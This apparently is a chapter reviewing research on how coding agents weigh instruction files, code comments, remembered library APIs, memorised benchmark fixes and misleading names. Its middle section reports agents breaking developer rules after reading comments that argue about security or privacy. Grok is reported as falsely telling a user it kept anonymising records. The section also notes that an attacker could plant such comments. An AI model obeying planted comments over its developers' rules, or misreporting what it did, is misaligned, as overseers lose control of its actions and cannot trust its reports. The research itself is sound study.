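Whether an agent used the old path depended mostly on whether the task led there. Every fix in the first project ended with a test run, so the agents almost always used the documented command. In the second project, they went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. In the third, the bugs were in the same package as the relocated file, but no fix required that file, and no agent looked for it at the old path. Evidently, an outdated line in the context can do no visible harm if the task doesn't involve it.

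Sonnet sometimes followed the outdated line even when it had better information. When the report named the faulty function and its current module, Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20 runs.

An agent can discover a wrong path from the project itself, unlike a wrong convention. It finds that the folder doesn't exist and looks elsewhere. The agent recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, typically within two more tool calls. Agents fixed the bug in nearly every run under all three versions, so success rates alone would have shown no harm.

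The extra effort was small and uncertain. Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls with the outdated test command and 5.8 with the corrected one, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Haiku's typical run was slightly shorter with the outdated command, but its runs varied too much to support a conclusion.

The more serious problem was that some checks appeared to pass without running any tests. The old test folder no longer existed, so the test program found no tests and stopped with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail` or `head` to shorten it, and that second command succeeded, so the harness reported success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command. The agents noticed and tried again, but a less careful agent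 could have delivered an untested fix.

The agent's final message mentioned the outdated line in only 21 of the 133 runs, and the agent never corrected it. Leaving the file alone was arguably right, because the user had asked only for a bug fix. But a sentence about the line in the final message would have prevented the same detour in later sessions.

Correcting the line worked better than deleting it, as in Mohammadi's experiment. Without the steps for adding a component, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code in 20 of 80 runs. Without the test command, Sonnet needed as many tool calls as it did with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests. The results cover only three lines in three projects, with small bugs and two models from one company, so they don't show how often outdated lines mislead agents in general.

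### Comments that outweigh the file

Code alone had little influence against a written rule in these experiments, but comments in the code can have much more. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that some agents broke rules in their instruction file after reading comments that cited security or privacy. These comments were arguments about what the agent should write, not false descriptions of what the code does.

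The team used OpenCode, an open-source harness that places AGENTS.md in the system prompt. In each run, the agent received 12 requests in random order, each for some functionality in a particular file. A rule in AGENTS.md favoured one of two competing values:

- *Utility or privacy*: on an analytics platform, the agent had to pass on complete user records, or had to anonymise them.
- *Convenience or security*: in a login system, it had to write test passwords into the source code, or had to keep them out.
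- *Efficiency or security*: in a payment service, it had to rely on an earlier identity check to save time, or had to repeat the check before each sensitive operation.

For each pair, the researchers tested both versions of the rule, with and without comments that argued against it. The comments appeared before important functions and at the top of files, and ranged from casual advice to official-sounding warnings. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1) completed ten runs in each condition.

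A script checked the agent's code for a telltale pattern, such as anonymisation being switched on. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether a violation looked intentional. The script didn't count requests that the agent refused.

The effect of the comments depended on what they argued for. When the rule required complete user records and the comments argued for privacy, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it almost every time, and Haiku 4.5 also broke it much more often. When the rule required anonymised records and the comments argued for complete ones, both models almost never broke it. Similarly, both models increasingly refused to write passwords into the code when the rule required it, but seldom wrote them in when the rule forbade it.

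The pattern wasn't universal. In the payment service, only GPT-5 mini drifted much, and Grok's clearest drift went in the opposite direction. Comments about the usefulness of complete data led Grok to stop anonymising records, and it told the user it had. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok's training for privacy may be weaker.

Violations often became more frequent over the 12 requests. In the payment service, where the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. The requests came in random order, so the later ones weren't harder on average. But as a run goes on, the agent reads more comments, its context gets longer, and it accumulates functions of its own that already break the rule. It may have copied those functions, much as the small models in the retry experiments copied their failed programs. One way to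 separate these possible causes would be to give the agent eleven requests without comments and add the comments just before the twelfth.

Some violations had nothing to do with the comments. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly left out the required passwords even when the code contained no argument against them. Gemini didn't classify these omissions as intentional, so the models may have simply failed to carry out a detailed rule. The script can't distinguish such failures from deliberate violations, because it counts every file without the required password as a violation.

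Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only values related to safety, in small codebases, with rules contrived to force a choice between two options. The comments for each value also had to be worded differently, so more persuasive comments on one side could explain part of the asymmetry.

Ignoring such comments may not always be right. If the shop's AGENTS.md requires complete customer records and a comment reports a new legal duty to anonymise them, the comment may be right and the rule outdated. But the agent has no reliable way to know who wrote the comment. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker who can add code to the project could invent a security concern to make an agent disobey legitimate instructions. Asking the developer is safer than silently following either the rule or the comment.

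### What could explain both results

| Experiment | Where the rule stood | What contradicted it | What the agents usually followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | A document in the project folder | Code | The rule |
| Xu and Wu | Instruction file, in a user message | Code | The rule |
| Saebo and colleagues | Instruction file, in the system prompt | Comments that cited security or privacy | The comments, in some models and increasingly over time |

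A strict ranking of channels can't explain the results in the table. In OpenCode the rule ranked highest, and the comments, which the agents read in source files, ranked lowest. If only rank mattered, the comments should have been overridden at least as reliably as the code was in Xu and Wu's projects. No experiment has compared the two situations directly, so what follows is inference.

One difference is the content of the rules. Choosing between `print()` and logging is largely a matter of taste, while developers train models to avoid exposing passwords and personal data. In the main experiment in *Harness-IF*, all 12 models followed rules that went against their usual behaviour 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points less often than rules in general, which supports the idea that this difference matters. Claude Code's reluctance to follow the file on money also supports it.

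However, a gap of a few points is much smaller than the swing Saebo and colleagues observed. Haiku 4.5 almost always followed the rule to pass on complete records until the comments appeared. So the model's values alone didn't cause it to break the rule, but they may have made it more likely to do so when given an argument for it.

The form of the opposing text may matter as well. Code shows a convention without stating that anyone should follow it, whereas a comment can state what to do and why. If agents give explicit statements more weight than patterns, they should follow written rules over the code, but might follow a comment over a rule. This would also explain the success of STYLE.md, but not the asymmetry, since the comments were explicit in both directions. The content probably matters too.

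The two teams also tested different models. Saebo's used GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, while Xu and Wu used the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which may resist such comments better. Guo and colleagues report that their further training on the hierarchy also brought GPT-5 mini close to a perfect score on an internal set of prompt-injection tests. Repeating Saebo's experiment on the model before and after that training would show whether the comments still work.

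An experiment with a single set of agents could separate the effect of a rule's content from the effect of the form in which it is contradicted. It would use two rules, one about logging and one about passwords, and contradict each first with code alone and then with comments. If form matters, comments should make agents less likely to follow even the logging rule. If content matters, code that keeps passwords out of the source should be enough, without comments, to make agents less likely to follow a rule that requires them there.

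## Remembered solutions and outdated library knowledge

In each of these conflicts, the context contained both sides. A model's training can also contradict what the agent reads. Suppose the shop's sales report groups orders by size, and the agent has to write the line that counts them. Older versions of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, had a function for this. The developers later removed it, and the release notes tell programmers to call NumPy, a related library, directly:

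```python
counts, edges = scipy.histogram(order_totals)   # before: no longer exists
counts, edges = numpy.histogram(order_totals)   # after
```

The agent may open the release notes and still write the first line, which it saw many times in training.

Researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a procedure. The experimenter gives the model a request *q* on its own and records the answer, *M*(*q*), as the model's parametric knowledge, whether or not it is true. She then adds a text *c* that contradicts this answer and asks again. The new answer, *M*(*c*, *q*), can follow the text, repeat what the model remembered, or do neither. The missing-fact count *D* treats memory only as a help, so it doesn't capture this kind of conflict either.

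The harm depends on what happened to the old function. If it no longer exists, the program stops with an error, and an agent that runs its code can correct the call. If the developers have only deprecated it, meaning they advise against using it, the call still works and every test may pass.

### 270 library changes

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 changes to popular Python libraries. All the changes came out after December 2023, and the team chose models whose training data ended before then. Ten of the models were open, with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1 families, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In 45 cases a library had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. In 128 it had changed a function's name, parameters or return type, and in 97 it had added a new function.

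For each change, the model had to write a short example that used the current version. The prompt contained a brief description of the change, either alone or with the function's documentation. In a third setup, the model also had to reason before writing, then check its code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary, which the paper calls self-reflection.

The team first measured the adoption rate, the share of examples that made at least some use of the change. GPT-5 mini judged adoption, and its judgments matched human labels on 91.4% of 1,000 examples. The team then measured the executable rate, the share of adopting examples that ran without an error in the right version of the library.

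| In the prompt | Adopted the change | Ran, of those that adopted it | Adopted and ran, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-reflection | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

The middle columns give the three kinds of change equal weight, while the last column counts all 2,970 requests.

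Documentation made the largest difference, but much of that gain came from supplying missing facts rather than correcting outdated memory. A model that has only a sentence about a new function can't know its parameters.

Ashik and colleagues report that reasoning and self-reflection raised the executable rate by about 11% in relative terms, or 7.5 percentage points. Reasoning alone contributed little. The relative gain from the two together was only 2.1% for deprecated functions, the kind of change in the SciPy example, compared with 16.8% for modified functions and 17.5% for new ones. Nearly half of the average gain on modified functions came from one model, CodeLlama-13B, whose executable rate on those functions rose from 14% to 64%.

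For deprecated functions, the self-reflection prompt requested a second look and also included an instruction to make sure that the old function did not appear in the code. A fairer comparison would put the same instruction in the first prompt.

### How often the old call survives

Even with the fullest prompt, 976 of the 2,970 requests failed. GPT-5 mini sorted the failures into types, and the paper's percentages translate into roughly these counts:

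| What went wrong | Requests |
|---|---|
| Ignored the change | 82 |
| Used only the old function | 32 |
| Mixed the old and new functions | 24 |
| Did not adopt the change for another reason, such as an invented function | 57 |
| Adopted the change with wrong parameters | 208 |
| Adopted the change but misused it in another way | 199 |
| Adopted the change but failed on an unrelated error | 374 |

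The second and third rows cover the simple case, in which the model has the documentation and still writes the old call. Together they contain 56 requests, just under 2% of the total.

Memory probably caused some of the failures in the other rows too. NumPy 2.0 introduced the function `np.unique_values`. When the team asked GPT-4o mini to demonstrate it and supplied the documentation, the model called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. GPT-5 mini classified this as ignoring the change, but GPT-4o mini evidently fell back on a familiar function with a similar name. Wrong parameters may also come from older versions of a library. If memory caused every ignored change and every wrong parameter, the total would be 346 requests, or 12%.

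That is surely too high, because some of these errors have simpler causes. In one example, GPT-4o mini passed the rule name `genz-malek` to a new SciPy function. The paper treats the name as invented, but SciPy has a rule called `genz-malik`, so the model seems to have misspelled it.

The experiment lacks a control in which the same models are asked for examples of functions that had not changed, again with documentation. Small models make ordinary mistakes on such requests too, so only the additional failures on changed functions would count as evidence of a conflict. The 374 unrelated errors suggest that there were many ordinary mistakes.

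Models seem to make outdated calls much more often when they aren't told about a library change. In a 2025 study summarised by Ashik's team, Wang and colleagues found that 25 to 38% of the relevant calls in models' completions were to deprecated functions. Ashik's and Wang's teams used different tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but documentation appears to prevent most cases where a model simply goes back to an old function.

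All 11 models are old, and none of them could run its code and read the error message. A current agent would probably repair many of the calls that failed, but it would get no error from `np.unique`, which still works.

### Renaming a familiar library

One way to measure how much a model relies on memory is to change the names in a library it knows. Mohammadi and colleagues did this with Pydantic, the data-checking library from their experiments on cluttered files. This time the models did the same migration without seeing the repository or using any tools. In 32 of 36 trials, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests, so they could do much of the job from memory.

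The team then added a layer over the library that changed its names but not its behaviour. For example, `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. In 66 of 70 trials, seven models from different families passed the same 24 tests, which covered ordinary parts of a web application. The failed tests depended on the renamed rules for validation, settings and configuration.

Seven models failed in exactly the same place, which can happen without identical memories. As the team notes about a related experiment, code with many renamed symbols often can't be imported at all, and every trial in which this happens gets the same score. The models also couldn't open the files to look up the new names. Their failure shows that the familiar names had accounted for about 29 tests, but not that the models would ignore new names they had read.

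In a further experiment, which comes closer to a conflict, the team renamed 5, 10 or 19 of the library's symbols. For each renamed symbol, they recorded whether the agent wrote the new name, the old name, both, or a name that appeared in neither version.

| Symbols renamed | New name only | Both names | Old name only, or an invented one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% | 47% |
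| 19 | 18% | 39% | 43% |

With five renamed symbols, the agents invented no names, so the whole 62% consists of old ones. The agents used the new names less consistently once most of the library looked unfamiliar. An agent might base one class on `RexBase` and the next on `BaseModel`. Such a program is hard to repair because neither set of names fits all of it.

In the same team's experiment on written standards, by contrast, agents always followed the document. One possible reason is that the instructions in a standard are explicit, while a renamed library requires the agent to replace a habit at dozens of points in the code. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. The 52 trials in the renaming experiment also used made-up names, which a model may be less likely to adopt than a real change with a release note.

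Agents with tools can look up a new name, which should weaken the effect, but there is very little evidence on this. On the cluttered Pydantic repository, Claude Code succeeded in 1 of 6 runs with the original names and 0 of 3 with the new ones, while Codex CLI succeeded in 2 of 6 and 2 of 3.

Familiarity can sometimes help with a new library. Besides the four invented libraries that no model could guess, the team made a fifth, Flareforge, which handled errors in a style familiar from the languages Rust and Elm. Without any documentation, five of the models most often met 3 of its 12 requirements by analogy, but they missed a renamed function specific to this library.

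### Looking for the conflict inside the model

If a harness could detect that a model was about to rely on memory, it could stop the agent before the edit. Bae and colleagues looked for a signal that would allow this in three versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

They first had each model solve short Python problems and noted the functions and operators it used. Then they repeated each problem with an invented claim, for example that Python's developers had removed one of those functions. The models kept using the "removed" function in 95% of cases at 1 billion parameters and 83% at 8 billion. When the claim also named a replacement, the largest model used only the new function in 26% of cases and both functions in 14%. The two smaller models used both in about 4%.

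There is some reason to reject such claims, because Python's developers are unlikely to remove its basic functions, let alone an operator like `+`, and someone who ignored the claims would usually end up with working code. The experiment is therefore a weak guide to how models respond to real release notes.

Models seem to resist a false prompt more when their memory of the fact is stronger. When a prompt simply stated a false answer, the largest model accepted it less than 1% of the time for countries' capitals but 77% of the time for winners of Olympic events. Bae and colleagues attribute the gap to how often each fact appears in training data. By that reasoning, an old call from a very popular library should be the hardest to override. Larger models were more likely to keep to the capitals they remembered, but on code they followed the prompt more often.

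To detect a conflict, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. For the activations *h* in one layer, at the first token of the answer, the probe estimates the probability of one of the two cases as

P = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. When the team trained and tested the probe on code, it reached 100% accuracy in many layers. That is less impressive than it looks, because half of the 468 prompts contained an invented change and half didn't. The probe may have learned to recognise the added sentence.

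A harder test used a probe trained on capitals and Olympic winners to classify the coding prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 80.65% in one layer out of 32 and 73% in the next, but stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing, in nearly all the others. Choosing the best of 32 layers after seeing the test results also inflates the top score. A more flexible probe, which should pick up anything the simple one can, scored 50% in the same layer where the simple one reached 80.65%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe was right only 28% of the time in one layer, so the pattern it had learned from the questions usually led to the wrong answer on code.

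The team then tried to steer the models. They computed the average difference between activations with and without a conflict, kept the part along the probe's direction, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer switched to the intended source.

With the probe trained on the questions, steering changed 12.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on coding tasks. The abstract describes this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as the success rate itself. Steering towards memory worked in 25% of cases, and steering towards the new information, which is what a developer would want, worked in 9%. Probes trained on code did somewhat better for the smallest model, but moved at most 24% of answers towards the new information. When the new information was that a function had been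 removed, an answer counted as following it if the function was absent, even if the program didn't work.

A harness can't use any of this yet. Searching the text for the old function name takes less compute, works with models whose activations aren't available, and finds the error whenever the developer knows which name to look for.

### What models recall of SWE-bench Verified

Models can also memorize whole solutions. The issues in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public, so both were probably in the training data of later models. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models could recall of these tasks before being shown any code.

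Human experts divided each issue into small pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. They gave a model the task's identifier and a few of the pieces, then added more in later rounds. After each round, they compared the model's output with the actual fix and looked for details that were not in the prompt. They distinguished three levels of recall: the files or functions affected, the logic of the repair, and the text of the patch or its tests.

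Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and could reproduce parts of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%.

The lower figure is the better evidence, because a particular line of a patch is much harder to guess than the file it belongs in. A model that knows Django well can often guess which file handles a certain kind of database query without having seen the fix, as an experienced Django developer could. The experts could have estimated the share of lucky guesses by following the same procedure with issues newer than the models.

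For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues did use newer issues as a control. They disguised the tasks in four ways:

- They reworded the issue.
- They renamed the project's own files, classes and functions consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.
- They changed the order of functions and classes within files.
- They rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did.

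The renaming program showed the agent only the new names and translated its commands back to the original names before carrying them out. For the reordered and rewritten versions, the team ran the project's tests to confirm that everything that had worked still worked and that the bug was still there.

With all four changes, the share of issues that agents fixed at the first attempt fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Renaming was the most harmful single change. The agents also took more steps, and over 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository.

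Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, and an odd name like `LedgerSuite` could mislead an agent that had never seen Django. This is why the newer issues matter. If *K* is the success rate on possibly memorised issues and *N* the rate on newer ones, and a prime marks the disguised version, then the part of the loss that comes from familiarity is

(*K* − *K′*) − (*N* − *N′*)

The disguise left the success rate about the same on issues from after the models' release, so the second bracket is close to zero and familiarity accounts for nearly all of the loss. This assumes that, without familiarity, the disguise would lower the success rate equally on both sets of issues, which come from different collections. The disguise still increased the number of steps on the newer issues, so part of the extra effort is unrelated to memory.

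"Familiarity" includes general knowledge of a repository as well as memory of a patch. An agent that knows where Django keeps its query code finds the right file sooner, and that knowledge is just as useful for an issue nobody has reported yet. The disguise removed this knowledge along with any memory of the fix. Chen's team saw a similar but smaller effect when agents answered questions about a repository, a task with no patch to remember. Answer quality fell by up to 4.64 points, and the agents took 18 to 43% more actions.

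A score on SWE-bench Verified therefore overstates how well an agent would do on a private codebase like the shop's, though it may predict fairly well how the agent would do on the next Django issue.

### When the remembered answer is wrong

In Chen's experiment, the remembered fix was correct, and the agents did worse when they could no longer recognise the task. This is evidence that memory inflates scores, but it doesn't show that memory makes an agent give the familiar answer after someone has changed the task, as with the shop's yen prices.

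The two claims require different experiments:

| | The correct answer stays the same | The correct answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The task looks familiar | Original benchmark | Would the agent give the old answer? |
| The task looks unfamiliar | Chen's disguised version | Control |

The left column shows how much an agent gains from recognising a task. To find out whether recognition misleads it, researchers need the right column. They could take an issue whose patch the model can recite and change one requirement so that this patch becomes wrong. They would then measure how often the agent submits the old fix anyway, and compare

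P(old fix | changed task, familiar names) − P(old fix | changed task, disguised names)

An agent might also submit the old fix because it misread the new requirement, but misreading should cause this about equally often under either set of names. A positive difference would therefore suggest that the agent remembered the old fix.

Abraham Luchins ran this kind of experiment on people with his water-jar problems, published in 1942. Participants had to measure out a given amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, they could fill the second jar, then use it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with this solution, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works, but 23 − 3 is much quicker, and many people didn't see it. They then got jars of 28, 76 and 3 and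 a target of 25. The practised method gives 42 here, and some of the participants who had practised it failed to find the correct answer, 28 − 3. Psychologists call this fixation on a practised method a mental set.

The last two problems separate the two claims. When the target is 20, habit only adds effort, which a count of right answers doesn't measure, but when the target is 25, habit produces an error. Most coding benchmarks resemble the problem with a target of 20, because the familiar fix still passes the tests. The comparison with people is limited, though, because Luchins's participants acquired their habit minutes earlier. That is closer to an agent anchoring on its own previous attempts than to one recalling something from training.

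Most of the evidence that coding agents rely on memory even when the task has been altered concerns single names. In the 56 requests, models kept an old function despite the documentation, and agents wrote old names after Mohammadi's team had renamed parts of Pydantic. The bug-completion experiments of Guo, Ye and colleagues hint that this may also happen with whole lines, since GPT-4o apparently remembered some of the older bugs word for word. But the researchers had not told the model that the remembered lines were wrong.

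An agent that writes `BaseModel` instead of `RexBase` has used a familiar name out of habit, but it may still have understood the task. These experiments don't show whether it would also repeat a remembered patch after the requirement had changed. The published results are much stronger evidence for inflated scores than for agents giving familiar answers to altered tasks.

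## Misleading names, comments and code layout

An agent can also misread code it has never seen before, because the words in the code suggest the wrong thing. Suppose the online shop contains this function:

```python
def sort_ascending(prices):
    result = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        if price > result:
            result = price
    return result
```

For prices of 1999, 500 and 1250 cents, someone who reads only the name expects the list [500, 1250, 1999]. The function actually returns the single number 1999, because the loop changes `result` only when it reaches a larger price. If an agent trusts the name and writes `sort_ascending(prices)[0]` to get the lowest price, the program crashes, because a number has no first item.

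### When a name is good evidence

Programmers usually choose names that describe what their code does, and language models learn from a lot of this code. If `invoice.py` calls a function named `apply_tax`, an agent can often work on the surrounding lines without opening the file that defines the function. Comments also save an agent from reading the code they describe.

A name should lose this influence once the agent has read the code behind it. Let *n* be a function's name, *b* its complete body and *o* its output for some input. Then

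P(*o* | *b*, *n*) = P(*o* | *b*)

A function's name has no effect on what Python computes, except in rare programs that look up functions by name while they run. It is therefore a mistake to rely on the name when the function's body is visible and contradicts it.

The name still matters when deciding what the function *should* do. Either the name or the loop in `sort_ascending` is wrong, and the function alone doesn't show which, but the code that calls it might. The function needs a new name if every caller treats the result as a single price, or a new body if the callers expect a list.

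### Giving a function another function's names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a test called Face/Off to measure how much models rely on names. They renamed the functions, parameters and variables in short programs, always consistently, so that each program still did the same thing. There were three kinds of new names:

- *Similar* names are words with a related meaning.
- *Anonymous* names are placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`.
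- *Confusing* names come from a different, randomly chosen function.

The models performed four tasks: judging whether a description matched a function, finding the function that fit a description, summarising a function in one sentence, and completing a function from its signature and first few lines.

| Task and model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
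| Matching, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Search, Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Summary, GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Completion, GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Completion, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

The matching score is the percentage of correct judgments, and guessing would give 50. The search score is 100 if the right function always comes first in the results. Summaries are scored on the words they share with a reference text, and completions on whether they pass tests.

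Confusing names gave the lowest score for every model on every task. In the matching task, GPT-4o-mini still rejected nearly all wrong descriptions, but it accepted only 39.2% of the right ones, down from 76.5% with the original names.

These drops may have occurred because the models lacked the helpful names or because the wrong names misled them. To find out which, the team asked models to choose between the correct description and the description of the function that had supplied the confusing names.

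| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The paper's best evidence comes from three of the models, which chose almost perfectly when the names meant nothing, so the code itself gave them enough information. With confusing names, the same three picked the description of the wrong function in 21 to 27% of cases. Lack of skill can't explain these errors, and neither can the strangeness of renamed code, since `func0` and `var0` are strange too.

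In one completion task, the function computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of its values from their mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholder names. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts even and odd numbers, although the line it had to continue from computed an average.

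The completion scores are harder to interpret than this example suggests. Many calculations begin with an average, so the name is legitimate evidence of what should come next, and a programmer might have made the same mistake. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also completed a surprising 89.4% of the functions with anonymous names, but it may have recognised some of the problems from training because they come from HumanEval, a public collection.

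Replacing only the function's name lowered summary scores more than replacing the name of one parameter or local variable, even though the function's name appeared 1.1 times per program on average.

### Warnings and retraining

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to reduce the effect of misleading names. One showed the model examples of renamed code with correct answers. The other warned that the names might be wrong and told the model to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several summary scores improved, but every model still did worse with confusing names than with the original ones. Even with the best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower than when the researchers put in the placeholders themselves, so removing a misleading name seems to work better than telling the model to ignore it.

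Retraining helped more. Training the small model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on code with anonymous names raised its summary score on confusing names from 12.3 to 16.0, but lowered its score on ordinary code from 22.2 to 20.7. An equal mix of original and anonymous code led to a smaller drop on ordinary code, to 21.3, and a smaller gain on confusing names, to 13.2. The team did not train any model on confusing names, so training on them directly might work better.

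The summary score is a poor measure of either remedy. When the team put all the words and symbols of a program in random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries scored 15.0, the same as for an intact program with anonymous names. The score therefore depends mostly on whether a summary mentions the right topic. A correct summary can also lose points because the renamed code no longer suggests the words in the reference summary.

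In a further experiment, none of the three models tested did significantly worse with changed names when the nearby code made a variable's type clear. A variable that starts as `[]`, for example, is a list whatever its name. The team selected 317 such variables from real projects and replaced each name with a placeholder or a name that suggests a different type. GPT-4o-mini identified 82.6% of the types with the original names, 79.5% with placeholders and 84.9% with misleading names.

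Shen and colleagues conclude that names matter less when the code nearby settles the answer. But in the type task they renamed only one variable, while in the main experiment they renamed everything defined in the program, so the smaller change might also explain why names mattered less. The team could separate the two explanations by renaming one variable at a time in the main tasks, or every variable in the type task.

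Face/Off dates from September 2026 but tests models from 2024 or earlier. The models also had no tools, while a coding agent could run `sort_ascending` and look at the result.

### False comments and rewritten loops

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what short Python programs return for a given input. It used 800 synthetic functions and 479 problems based on programs submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and changed the programs in ways that did not affect their results.

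| Change to the program | Average loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 4.6 |
| Conditions in a more complicated form | 1.6 |
| Added code that never runs | 6.5 |
| All three of these changes | 14.0 |
| Comments that contradict the code | 13.5 |
| Print statements with misleading messages | 13.3 |
| A plausible but wrong hint about the result | 11.1 |

The comments here make false claims about the code, unlike the comments that appealed to security or privacy and led agents to break a rule. Print statements did about as much harm as comments, so removing comments before the model reads the code would not solve the problem.

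Placeholder names lowered scores by 8.2 points on the LeetCode programs but only 2.4 on the synthetic ones. The smaller drop makes sense because the synthetic functions were all already called `f`. General false comments had fairly little effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its score on the LeetCode programs fell by 32.1 points when a comment gave a wrong hint about the result.

Most of these models had to answer immediately, in at most 200 tokens. Asking them to reason step by step reduced the losses without removing them. Three models trained to reason at length (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B) were less affected by most of the changes, but used two to three times as many tokens when the text contradicted the code. In one case, QwQ-32B produced over 12,000 redundant tokens after a wrong hint.

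Few tests cover newer models. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, used the same two collections and later added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 to the models they tested. They replaced variable names with random letters, reversed comparisons (`0 == x` for `x == 0`), swapped the two branches of if-else statements, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolled loops by moving the last pass or two to after the loop. For three of the nine models, the table shows the share of LeetCode programs whose result the model predicted correctly.

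| Change | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Renamed variables | 76.6% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Reversed comparisons | 58.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| Swapped branches | 50.7% | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| `while` loops | 49.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Unrolled loops | 18.4% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

The paper concludes from drops of up to 70 points that even the best models lack a stable understanding of code, but the results for unrolled loops suggest that the drops may come from the scoring. On both collections, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether that score was 24% or 100%. If unrolled loops were really hard to follow, weak and strong models should not lose the same proportion. More likely, only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled, and the rest counted as failures. The same problem may affect the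 other structural changes, because not every program contains a comparison or an if-else statement.

This doubt applies less to renaming, since nearly every program has variables. Eight of the nine models scored higher after renaming, possibly because each program had up to two renamed versions and the models had two chances. The ninth, Gemini 3, lost 31.9 points on the LeetCode programs and 10.5 on the synthetic ones, and the cause is unclear.

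The evidence on newer models is therefore mixed. GPT-5.2 had no trouble with meaningless names, while Gemini 3 apparently did. Human reviewers who read the models' explanations found flawed reasoning behind only 0.2% of these two models' correct answers, compared with 50% for Mistral 7B. However, both models may have seen the LeetCode problems in training, and random letters don't suggest a wrong meaning the way `sort_ascending` does.

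Chen and colleagues found that disguising a repository hardly changed success on issues newer than the models, which is somewhat reassuring for agents with tools.

### Hiding the file that needs fixing

File names and folder layout can guide an agent, as function names can. A developer who reports a wrong invoice total will expect the agent to start with `invoice.py`. In *REPOMIRAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that agents often need little beyond these cues. Of the SWE-bench Verified issues that GPT-5 solved, it had read only one file in 53.8% and at most three in 88.0%.

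The researchers then rearranged the repositories so that this shortcut no longer worked. Applied to the shop, their three changes would look like this:

- *Longer import paths*: `invoice.py` no longer imports Python's `json` library directly. It imports a file with a meaningless name, which imports another, and the library appears only after four such steps.
- *A hidden target*: the code in `invoice.py` moves to a file called something like `flux_cinder_hh.py`. A folder named `invoice` takes its place and loads the moved file, so the rest of the shop still works. Nearby are decoys, which are almost exact copies with small errors that the program never uses.
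- *Distant values*: constants such as the tax rate move from the code to separate data files.

The team checked that the projects' existing tests still passed and that the known fix still solved each issue. The agents used one simple harness with shell access.

| Model | Issues solved, original | Issues solved, rearranged | Average files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 1.7 → 7.1 |
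| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 2.8 → 7.0 |
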